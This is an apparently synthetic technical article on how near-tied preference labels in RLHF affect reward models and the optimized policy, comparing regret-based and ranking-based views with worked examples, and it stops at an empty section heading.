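# Near-tied preference comparisons and their effect on the optimized policy

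## Near-ties, preference labels and the policy trained on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers, called a response pair, and picks one. Developers collect many of these picks, called labels, fit a model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model to give more of the answers people would pick. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), the main reason for this approach is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or safety.

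Some pairs are easy to label. In an example in the survey, taken from the public preference dataset PRISM, one model names Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa and another names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator prefers the answer with Ramaphosa. Other pairs are near-ties, such as two correct answers, one of them slightly better worded. Annotators split almost evenly on these, and finding out which answer is ahead can take hundreds of labels. How much is lost by picking the wrong answer, and so whether those labels are worth buying, depends on how the labels are used afterward. The loss seems close to nothing if we consider only the two answers, since they are nearly equal in worth.

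### From labels to rewards

The usual starting assumption is that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good people find it. The reward gap of a pair is the difference $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the gap into the probability $p$ that an annotator prefers $y_1$:

$$p = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

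A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The formula depends only on this gap. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change the probability of any label, so we can't tell from the labels how good an answer is in absolute terms.

To estimate the rewards, developers train a reward model. They commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. They then choose the weights that maximize the probability of the observed labels under the formula above. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. All pairs share the same weights, so a label on one pair also changes the estimated reward gaps of other pairs.

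A gap of 1 is measured in units of the annotators' noise. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give a version of the model in which the noise $q$ varies from prompt to prompt and the preference probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta/q)$. Doubling both the gap and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so yes-or-no labels identify only the gap relative to the noise. A real difference can therefore look small if a vague prompt makes the labels noisier.

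Human judges seem to be less consistent when the difference between responses is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 response pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same side again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". With only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, this difference could be due to chance, but it led the researchers to run their later tests on the strong preferences only. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of benchmarks for long answers, reports a similar pattern. Annotators agreed less when the systems under comparison were close in quality, and substantially more when the study kept only three systems of clearly different quality.

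### What one label reveals about the gap

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. Information adds up over many observations, and the reciprocal of the total is roughly the variance of the best estimate. A Bradley–Terry label's information about the gap of its own pair is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for an exact tie and falls as the gap grows in either direction.

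| True gap | Preference probability $p$ | Information per label $p(1-p)$ | Labels needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | about 950 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | about 5,700 |

The last column assumes independent labels on that one pair and no information from other pairs. The fall occurs because one more label is almost entirely predictable if 98 of 100 annotators will choose the same answer. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for reward models, accordingly favours pairs whose preference probability is not too close to 0 or 1.

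A label on a near-tie improves the estimate of the gap more than a label on a lopsided pair does. But near-ties need the most labels to identify the winner, because the error in the estimate has to be smaller than the gap. With a gap of 1, about 20 labels put the estimate two standard errors away from zero. With a gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,600. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the general rule that telling a gap of $+d$ from a gap of $-d$ takes a number of labels on the order of $1/d^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. With a gap of 4, a handful of labels is enough to identify the winner, but measuring the gap precisely would take thousands.

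When fitting the weights of a whole reward model, the information in a comparison also depends on how the two responses differ. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives this information as $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of the pair's feature difference with itself, in effect the squared difference along each direction of the weights. Two near-copies have almost no feature difference, so annotators split evenly on them and the labels provide almost no information about the weights. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, add that if the candidates for a prompt are all near-duplicates, some of the weights cannot be learned no matter how many comparisons one collects. Two very different answers that are equally good are also a near-tie, but labels on them can be much more informative.

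Label counts can also mislead about which pairs are near-ties, meaning pairs with a small true gap. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as when a fluent answer contains a subtle falsehood. In Xing's model, an annotator's limited attention multiplies the true gap before the label is chosen. If the true gap is 2 and a hurried annotator's attention shrinks it to a twentieth, the labels split 52.5 to 47.5, exactly as they would for an attentive annotator and a true gap of 0.1. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting would treat both pairs as near-ties, though only the second has a small true gap.

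### From rewards to a policy

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response. Here it is usually the language model together with whatever procedure picks its final answer. The argument about near-ties depends largely on which of two kinds of policy the rewards are used to optimize.

In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This does not retrain the language model. The size of the lead doesn't affect the choice, so an answer that leads by 0.001 is selected just as one that leads by 5 would be. The order of the other answers doesn't matter either, because the user never sees them.

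The other kind spreads its probability. Developers train the language model to earn a high reward and charge it a penalty for moving away from the policy it started as, $\pi_0$. They want the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to chase its scores would drift towards answers that exploit the flaws. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

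where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ is the regularization strength, the weight of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, state in one line:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

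The denominator $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's, so the odds between any two responses are the starting odds times $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and a gap of 0.1 by about 1.1. A smaller $\beta$ increases the effect of every gap, until the policy almost always picks the top-scoring response. Under the formula, every gap moves the probabilities at least slightly, including gaps between answers that are far from the best. Training only approximates the formula, since algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approach it through many small updates.

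Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula in reverse to infer reward gaps from the optimal policy. The reward gap between two answers equals $\beta$ times the difference in how much training has raised each answer's log probability. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model lets developers train the policy directly on the labels, with the reward gap represented in the policy itself.

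### Two kinds of uncertainty

A developer choosing which pair to label next faces two kinds of uncertainty. Outcome uncertainty is how unpredictable the next label is, and reward uncertainty is how little she knows about the reward gap between the two responses. More labels reduce reward uncertainty, but if the pair is truly tied, each new label is still a coin toss. Much of the literature calls reward uncertainty *epistemic* and calls the label noise that would remain even if the gap were known *aleatoric*. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) defines both within a Bradley–Terry model.

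Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed how to separate the two by subtraction. Their method takes the entropy of the next label, which is its unpredictability in bits, and subtracts the entropy the label would have on average if one knew the true parameters. The difference is the information the label is expected to give about those parameters.

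If a pair's gap is known to be 0, its next label has one bit of entropy but provides no information about the gap. If the gap is equally likely to be $+2$ or $-2$, the next label also has one bit of entropy. Knowing the gap would make that label predictable with 88% accuracy and reduce its entropy to about 0.53 bits, so the label provides about 0.47 bits of information about the gap. A rule that ranks pairs only by the entropy of the next label scores both pairs equally. Houlsby and colleagues point to toy demonstrations in which such a rule repeatedly queries the same region, either close to the dividing line or where the labels are noisiest. In practice, it is easy to confuse uncertainty about the gap with noise in the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that query-selection rules usually target epistemic uncertainty, but that one measure it discusses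 quantifies the noise in the human's answers instead.

A near-tie is a pair whose true gap is close to zero. A pair is unresolved if the reward model predicts a small gap based on little evidence. An unresolved pair may be a near-tie, or one response may be clearly better.

Four invented pairs illustrate the difference. For each pair, a developer estimates the gap as $m$ and represents the uncertainty in that estimate by treating the true gap as normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A positive gap means the first response is better.

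| Pair | $m$ | $s$ | Range of two standard deviations | Chance that the second response is really better | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 50% | Known near-tie |
| P2 | 0 | 1 | −2 to 2 | 50% | Unresolved |
| P3 | 1 | 2 | −3 to 5 | 31% | Leaning, but very uncertain |
| P4 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 to 4 | about one in a billion | Settled |

The next label has an even predicted chance of going either way for both P1 and P2, but the estimated gap of zero is supported by much more evidence for P1. Reducing P1's standard deviation to 0.05 with direct labels alone would take about 1,600 of them, whereas the existing knowledge about P2 is equivalent to about four. The true gap for P2 has roughly a one-in-three chance of being larger than 1 in either direction, while the chance for P1 is practically zero.

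### Two questions about a precise gap

Learning the exact reward gap between two answers can change what the policy does while barely changing the reward it earns. Suppose the two leading answers to a travel question in best-of-N sampling recommend the train and the bus, and their true rewards differ by 0.01. Correcting their order changes the whole answer the user reads but changes the reward by only 0.01. Learning the gap cannot change the reward without also changing what the policy does.

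Regret is the true reward lost when a policy acts on the learned rewards instead of the true ones. Liu and colleagues stress that regret depends on the reward model's error at the answer the optimizer chooses, and that a good average fit to the labelled pairs does not guarantee a small error there. For a policy that spreads its probability across answers, the result can also include the penalty. Han and colleagues include it when they judge a choice of pairs by the final policy's objective value.

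There are three positions on how much near-ties matter. The first is that resolving them precisely is seldom worth the effort, because confusing two answers with almost equal reward loses almost no reward. The second, taken in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), is that the reward model should order every pair correctly and that near-ties are the informative pairs to ask about. The third is that most near-ties are harmless but some decide the result, so the task is to identify those that do.

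## The case that near-ties seldom affect what the policy achieves

Suppose a developer must choose which of two responses a policy gives to a prompt. She collects labels on the pair, estimates the reward gap and chooses the response with the higher estimated reward. If she chooses wrongly, her regret is the true reward gap between the two responses, so confusing two nearly equal responses loses very little reward. But the number of labels needed to avoid the mistake grows with the inverse square of the gap. At a gap of 0.01, she would need over 100,000 labels to avoid losing 0.01 units of reward.

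### The price of finding the better response

Close to a tie, each label carries a Fisher information of about 0.25, so an estimate from $n$ labels has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Call the true gap $g$ and count it as positive. The estimate varies around $g$ in a roughly normal distribution, and it has the right sign with probability $\Phi(g\sqrt{n}/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This chance is 95% at $z = 1.645$. Setting $g\sqrt{n}/2$ equal to 1.645 and solving for $n$ gives

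$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.645}{g}\right)^2 \approx \frac{10.8}{g^2}$$

This 95% is one-sided, so the developer would choose the worse response for about 5 in 100 such pairs. The earlier figure of 1,600 labels for a gap of 0.1 used a stricter standard, two standard errors.

Choosing between the two responses by coin toss gives the worse one half the time, for an average loss of $g/2$. Using the labels to choose at 95% confidence lowers the average loss to $g/20$, a reduction of $0.45g$.

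| True gap | Labels for 95% confidence | Regret avoided | Regret avoided per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | about 1,080 | 0.045 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | about 108,000 | 0.0045 | 0.00000004 |

The benefit of each label is proportional to the cube of the gap between the two responses. If the gap is ten times smaller, choosing the worse response loses a tenth as much, and it takes a hundred times as many labels to tell which response is better, so each label is a thousandth as useful.

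If a million people send the same near-tied prompt, a loss of 0.0045 per answer adds up to 4,500 units of reward, which could justify collecting 108,000 labels. Popularity multiplies the regret on wider gaps too, so a developer with a limited budget would still do better to look for wider gaps first, unless the near-tied prompt is thousands of times more popular than the others.

By the 1950s, statisticians had designed experiments that could leave small differences unresolved. In *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, Bechhofer (1954) ranked means in problems where researchers usually tested whether the means were equal. The experimenter specifies certain differences between the means and a desired probability of ranking them correctly, and these determine how many observations to take. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations*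 (1957) gives tables for the same kind of design when each outcome is a success or a failure. The experimenter chooses a difference $d^*$ and a probability $P^*$, then looks up the smallest sample that will identify the best process with probability at least $P^*$ whenever its success probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least $d^*$.

Milton and Rizvi call this the "indifference-zone" approach and attribute it to Bechhofer. The zone contains the differences smaller than $d^*$, for which the design gives no guarantee. Branke, Chick and Schmidt, in *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, describe $d^*$ as the smallest difference in average performance that matters to the decision-maker. For preference labels, a zone of 0.1 and a probability of 95% would require about 1,080 labels on a pair, while a zone of 0.5 would require about 43. The developer can set the number of labels before she knows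 anything about the true gap.

An indifference zone is a crude way to express how much small gaps matter. With a zone of 0.1, the 95% guarantee covers a gap of 0.101 but not one of 0.099, although a mistake does practically the same harm in both cases. Above the threshold, the guarantee also counts a mistake over a gap of 0.1 the same as one over a gap of 5.

### Which pairs lose the most

A better measure multiplies the chance of a mistake by the loss it causes. Chick (2003), in *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, gives an example. A decision-maker who is wrong 99% of the time and pays $1 for each mistake loses $0.99 on average. One who is wrong only 1% of the time but pays $1,000 for each mistake loses $10 on average, about ten times as much. Chick's measure, expected opportunity cost, is the same as expected regret. Chick and Wu (2005), in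 *Selection Procedures with Frequentist Expected Opportunity Cost Bounds*, note that most earlier work had used the probability of a correct selection, and argue that opportunity cost makes more sense in business.

For a response pair with true gap $g$ and $n$ labels, the expected regret is roughly

$$g\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

Increasing the gap raises the first factor and lowers the second. With 100 labels on each pair, the results are:

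| True gap | Chance of choosing the worse response | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.020 |
| 0.15 | 23% | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.003 |
| 1 | less than one in a million | less than 0.000001 |

At a gap of 0.01, 100 labels are barely better than a coin toss at identifying the better response, but choosing the worse one loses almost nothing. A mistake at a gap of 1 would lose much more, but 100 labels almost never lead to one. The pair with a gap of 0.15 has the highest expected regret, almost seven times that of the closest pair.

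Substituting $u = g\sqrt{n}/2$ turns the expected regret into $(2/\sqrt{n})\,u\,\Phi(-u)$. Setting the derivative of $u\,\Phi(-u)$ to zero gives $\Phi(-u) = u\,\varphi(u)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The solution is $u \approx 0.75$, where $u\,\Phi(-u) \approx 0.17$. Expected regret therefore peaks at about $0.34/\sqrt{n}$, when the gap is about $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. This gap shrinks as the developer collects more labels, from 0.15 after 100 labels to 0.015 after 10,000, when the expected regret is at most 0.0034.

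Chick found the same curve for choosing between simulated systems, such as factory designs. As the difference between two systems shrinks to zero, the expected loss does too, because the penalty for a wrong choice vanishes even though the chance of one approaches one half. The expected loss also approaches zero as the difference grows, because the chance of a wrong choice falls faster than the penalty rises. In one of Chick's examples, quadrupling the sampling effort halves the most damaging difference, from 2.66 to 1.33, and the bound on the loss, from 0.576 to 0.288, which matches the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the formula above.

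Because the curve has a highest point, a developer can cap her expected regret without choosing an indifference zone. About 1,160 labels per pair keep expected regret below 0.01, whatever the gap. Pairs with gaps of around 0.044 are the ones that require so many. A pair with a gap of 0.01 couldn't exceed that limit even with no labels, yet ordering it correctly with 95% confidence would take the 108,000 labels calculated above.

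Research on bandit problems contains a similar result. In these problems, a learner repeatedly tries options called arms, each with an unknown average payoff. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study a learner who can try the arms $n$ times and must then recommend one. The simple regret is the best arm's average payoff minus that of the recommended arm. Their example is a company that tests several formulas for a skin cream before selling one. Losses during the test don't matter, so the company should care only about the quality of the cream it sells.

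Bubeck and colleagues object to scoring the recommendation as simply right or wrong, because this ignores how close the recommended arm may be to the best one. For a learner who tries all $K$ arms equally often and recommends the one with the highest average, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}] \le \sum_i \Delta_i \exp\!\left(-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how far arm $i$ falls short of the best arm. Each term is again the cost of a mistake times a limit on its probability. If the gaps stay fixed, the bound falls exponentially with $n$. If an adversary can choose the gaps after seeing $n$, the best any learner can guarantee falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the adversary can always pick gaps near the peak. To obtain their worst-case bound, Bubeck and colleagues split the arms at a threshold $\varepsilon$. Recommending an arm within $\varepsilon$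 of the best loses at most $\varepsilon$, and the learner is unlikely to recommend an arm further away. The proof never needs the order of the arms near the top.

Finding the best arm is a much harder problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures its difficulty as the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the inferior arms. If three arms trail the best by 0.01, 0.5 and 1, the sum is 10,005, of which the first arm contributes 10,000. A learner that must identify the best arm would therefore devote nearly all its effort to a difference of 0.01. Best-arm identification is nonetheless the dominant setting for pure exploration, according to *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022), which calls simple regret the least understood measure.

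### The value of learning a gap

These calculations use the true gap, which the developer doesn't know. She has only her estimate $m$ and its standard deviation $s$, and must decide whether to find out more.

Suppose $m$ is positive, so she currently favours the first response, and someone offers to tell her the exact gap. If it turns out to be positive, she keeps her choice and the information has gained her nothing. If it turns out to be negative, she switches and gains the size of the gap. The value of the information is the average of these gains over everything she thinks the gap might be. For a normal distribution, and allowing for a negative $m$ as well, this comes to

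$$V = s\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - \frac{|m|}{s}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the function $\Psi$ from Chick and Inoue (1998), *Sequential Allocations That Reduce Risk for Multiple Comparisons*, evaluated at $|m|/s$. They use one such term for each rival of the current leader to divide computing time among simulated systems. Their method therefore considers both how far behind each rival seems to be and how uncertain its performance is. They contrast this with widely used older techniques that set sample sizes from the uncertainty alone.

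For pair P3, $m = 1$ and $s = 2$, so $|m|/s$ is 0.5. The density $\varphi(0.5)$ is 0.352 and $\Phi(-0.5)$ is 0.309. The bracketed term is $0.352 - 0.5 \times 0.309 = 0.198$, and doubling it gives 0.396. The table below gives the results for all four pairs. The last column gives the value of one more label, which the developer uses to update her estimate before choosing.

| Pair | $m$ | $s$ | Value of learning the gap exactly | Value of one more label |
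|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, known near-tie | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| P2, unresolved | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| P3, leaning but very uncertain | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| P4, settled | 3 | 0.5 | less than a billionth | 0 |

P1 and P2 have equally unpredictable labels, but learning the gap exactly is worth twenty times as much for P2, because even perfect information about P1 could prevent only a tiny loss for the developer. One label on P2 is worth over 300 times as much as one on P1, and about half as much as learning P2's gap exactly.

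The next label for P3 is worth as much as the next label for P2, although it is easier to predict. An annotator has about a 65% chance of preferring the first response in P3, and a 50% chance in P1 and P2. A rule based on outcome uncertainty would therefore pick P1, the known near-tie, ahead of P3. Under the value-of-information formula, P3 is worth far more than P1 because the estimate for P3 could be badly wrong and a single label favouring the second response would reverse the choice.

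Under the formula, a pair that looks close can still be worth labeling. P2 looks close and is one of the two best pairs to ask about. Suppose it is in fact a tie and the labels keep splitting evenly. After 100 labels, $s$ would fall to about 0.20 and the value of learning the gap to about 0.08. Another 1,500 labels would bring the pair to the same state as P1, with a value of 0.02. The first 100 labels would have removed 0.32 of the expected regret and the next 1,500 only 0.06. The first labels on an unresolved pair are therefore worth collecting, but a long effort to find a winner isn't worthwhile once the pair has turned out to be close.

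Branke and colleagues describe a stopping rule of this kind, which continues sampling only while the estimated expected opportunity cost exceeds a chosen limit. They compared many selection procedures on a large set of simulated problems. A leading indifference-zone procedure was more efficient than the original value-of-information procedures, which ran until they had used up a fixed budget. The value-of-information procedures were among the most efficient when they could stop early, using either this rule or one based on the probability of a good selection. The experiments used simulated systems with normally distributed output, but they suggest that much of the saving comes from the stopping rule.

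### Learning preferences only as far as the decision needs

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) applied the value of information to questions about a person's preferences. They studied prenatal testing for Down's syndrome, where both available tests raise the risk of miscarriage and the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each possible outcome. The model had 108 outcomes, and measuring how much a patient values every one would take far too long.

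Clinicians usually measure such values by asking whether a patient would rather have a given outcome for certain or take a gamble with probability $p$ of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. They adjust $p$ until it reaches the indifference point, where the patient finds the two options equally good. Clinicians are therefore deliberately looking for a near-tie, but Chajewska and colleagues point out that people's answers are least reliable around the indifference point.

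Their algorithm starts instead from a probability distribution over the patient's values, learned from other patients. At each step it finds the best medical strategy under the current distribution, asks the question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution. It can switch to a different outcome after every question, and it stops when the expected loss from following the current recommendation is below a set threshold. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable question about an outcome always uses a $p$ at which two candidate strategies are equally good. The recommendation depends on which side of that point the patient's value lies, so her exact value matters only if it is close to the point where the recommendation changes.

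Using the recorded values of 51 pregnant women, they learned the distribution from four fifths of the women and tested the algorithm on the rest. Values ran from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the algorithm needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter one, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The first question was on average 0.41 away from the patient's indifference point, and the average over 20 questions was 0.21. The algorithm wasn't designed to avoid hard questions, but it mostly did, because the questions that mattered for the decision were usually not ones the patient would find nearly tied.

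This is good evidence that a sound decision can need very little precision about preferences, but some patients did much worse than average. In the worst case, a patient lost 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one. A rule that stops asking questions when the expected loss is small will sometimes stop too soon for an unusual person. The algorithm also treats every answer as correct, whereas near-ties are expensive in preference labelling because the answers are noisy. Noise would presumably make questions near the indifference point even less worth asking.

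*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* states that even relevant information about someone's preferences may barely improve the decision, and that a system can safely ignore such information if the burden of obtaining it outweighs the benefit. Later researchers used regret to choose which questions to ask, including Regan and Boutilier (2012) for planning, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, and Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) for robots, in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*.

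### What the argument assumes

The calculations estimate the effect of one pair at a time and leave out the information a label gives about other pairs. Small gaps can also add up. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses, each 0.01 better than the one before. Every neighbouring pair is a near-tie, but the best response beats the worst by 0.99. A developer who compared only neighbours and dismissed every difference would have no grounds for preferring the best response to the worst, though about 11 labels comparing those two directly would be enough to distinguish them with 95% confidence. The argument therefore holds for a single choice between two near-equal responses but can't be relied on for a long chain of such choices.

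It also assumes a policy that picks a single response, as best-of-N sampling does. If a policy spreads its probability over several responses, regret depends on both the size and the sign of the estimated gap, so the regret formula above is incomplete.

Finally, the argument considers only reward, but two answers with nearly equal reward, like the earlier train and bus recommendations, may still differ in ways that somebody cares about. The argument also depends on the true reward gap, because a mistake causes little regret only if that gap is small, and a large gap can look small in the labels. In Xing's example of a hurried annotator, a true gap of 2 produces the same labels as a gap of 0.1 would with full attention. After 100 such labels, the developer would have a 31% chance of choosing the worse response. If she took the pair for a near-tie, she would estimate her expected regret at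 about 0.03, but it would really be about 0.62.

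## The case for getting every comparison right

The regret calculations score a reward model by the answer it leads a developer to choose. Some researchers apply a stricter standard, under which the model must rank the better response first in every pair. A mistake over a gap of 0.01 then counts as much as a mistake over a gap of 5, so a developer can't leave near-ties unresolved.

### Counting misordered pairs

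Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. They treat reward learning as a ranking problem because they want a preference model that correctly ranks the answers to many possible questions. Their learner has a set of questions with several answers each and a budget of $n$ queries. When the budget runs out, it ranks the answers to every question. Its ranking loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order, regardless of the gap between the two answers in each pair.

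If annotators give each answer a noisy score, and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ranking loss}] \le 2\sum_{\text{pairs}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2 n}{8d}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap of each pair. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for annotators who rank the answers. The regret bound of Bubeck and colleagues has almost the same form, but it multiplies each exponential by the gap. That factor makes the smallest gaps nearly irrelevant to regret. Without it, they dominate. With 10 features and 1,000 queries, a pair with a gap of 1 adds less than 0.00001 to the ranking bound. A pair with a gap of 0.1 adds about 1.8, which is more than the one mistake it could possibly cause, so the bound promises nothing about that pair.

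### Designs that shrink uncertainty

To order many pairs from few labels, the learner needs good estimates of the feature weights. Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements for this purpose, in a field called optimal experimental design. They start from the Fisher information matrix $M$, which is the sum of the information in all the labels. A label on a pair with feature difference $z$ contributes $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the estimate.

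D-optimal design makes this ellipsoid as small as possible in volume. The volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$, so the designer maximizes the determinant of $M$. G-optimal design looks at the predicted gaps instead of the weights. The variance of the predicted gap for a pair is $z^\top M^{-1} z$, and the designer minimizes the largest such variance over all pairs. (Other criteria use a trace, as Han and colleagues do.)

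Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for length and one for accuracy. Half the available pairs differ only by one unit of length, and the other half differ only by one unit of accuracy. All the pairs are close enough to ties that each label provides information of 0.25. The developer can afford 100 labels.

| Labels on length and on accuracy | Determinant of $M$ | Variance of the predicted gaps |
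|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 156 | 0.08 and 0.08 |
| 90 and 10 | 56 | 0.04 and 0.40 |

The uneven split gives an ellipse with two thirds more area and a largest variance five times as high, so the even split is better by both criteria. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same allocation in ordinary linear regression. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to lists of answers and show that the best allocation never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different lists. With 10 features, feedback on 55 different questions is enough, even if the learner must rank the answers to 2,000. A learner that aims to order every near-tie may therefore get no feedback on most of them and infer their order from the shared weights.

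### Applying the designs to preference labels

The information in a label depends on $p(1-p)$, which depends on the gap the developer is trying to learn. Mukherjee and colleagues replace this factor with a constant lower bound. Their algorithm can then choose the whole allocation before anyone labels anything, but it treats a near-tie and a lopsided pair alike if their feature differences are the same.

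Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the factor $p(1-p)$ and re-estimate it as labels arrive. At each step they choose the pair and annotator that would raise the determinant most. If all annotators are equally reliable, one more label multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,v$, where $v$ is the current variance of that pair's predicted gap. The rule therefore favors near-ties, but a pair with a gap of 4 raises the determinant as much as a tie if its predicted gap has 14 times the variance. Liu and colleagues defend D-optimality by arguing that a poor estimate in any direction of the weights may lead to incorrect rankings.

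*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest of these rules. Its algorithm, APO, selects the pair whose gap has the widest confidence interval for people to label. Zhao and Jun class APO as a G-optimal method, but Das and colleagues aim for low regret on the worst prompt, which they prove falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ with $T$ labels. A developer can thus use a width-based design without aiming to order every pair correctly. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) similarly uses experimental design to choose which of an agent's trajectories people should compare.

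Das and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing prompts at random fails. Of $N$ prompts, all but one have answers that differ in the same feature, and the answers to the odd one differ mainly in another. With 1,000 prompts and 50 random queries, the learner misses the odd prompt 95% of the time. It then extrapolates from the other prompts and picks the wrong answer to the odd one. The true gap between that prompt's answers is 6.9, so a single label would almost certainly have revealed the better one. The most useful comparison to label in this case has a large gap and unfamiliar features, and is not a near-tie.

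In experiments, these designs often beat random selection by a wide margin. Mukherjee and colleagues tested their algorithm on 2,000 questions with five answers each from the Nectar dataset. After 150 queries, it reached the ranking loss that APO, the next-best method, reached after 500. On 2,000 Anthropic questions with two answers each, it needed 300 queries, while the next-best methods needed 1,000. But they simulated the annotators with a fitted linear model, so the assumptions behind the design held exactly.

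Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. A reward model trained on 5% of the labels, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. They then built a pool of 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with helpful and harmless answers. They made more than half of the pairs close, meaning that another reward model scored the two answers less than 1 apart. With 2,000 labels from this pool, the policy trained on APO's choices beat the policy trained on random choices in about 60% of comparisons.

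Liu and colleagues got less favourable results for pair selection. They trained reward models on 5,000 labels from PRISM, in which people scored two to four responses to each prompt. Each reward model then picked one response per prompt, as in best-of-N sampling, and the researchers averaged the human scores of the picks.

| How the method chose pairs and annotators | Average score, batches of 50 labels | Average score, batches of 100 labels |
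|---|---|---|
| Both by D-optimal design | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators by D-optimal design, pairs at random | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Both at random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Pairs by D-optimal design, annotators at random | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs by APO, annotators at random | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Choosing pairs by D-optimal design led to slightly worse picks than choosing them at random, unless the method also chose the annotators. In a simulation by the same researchers, however, D-optimal selection cut the determinant of the estimator's covariance to about a five-thousandth of its value under random selection. The simulated reward was linear in five known features. On PRISM, the model had to estimate 3,072 weights from 5,000 labels, and a linear model may describe people's preferences poorly. If so, reducing the variance of the weights wouldn't correct that error.

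### The argument for querying near-ties

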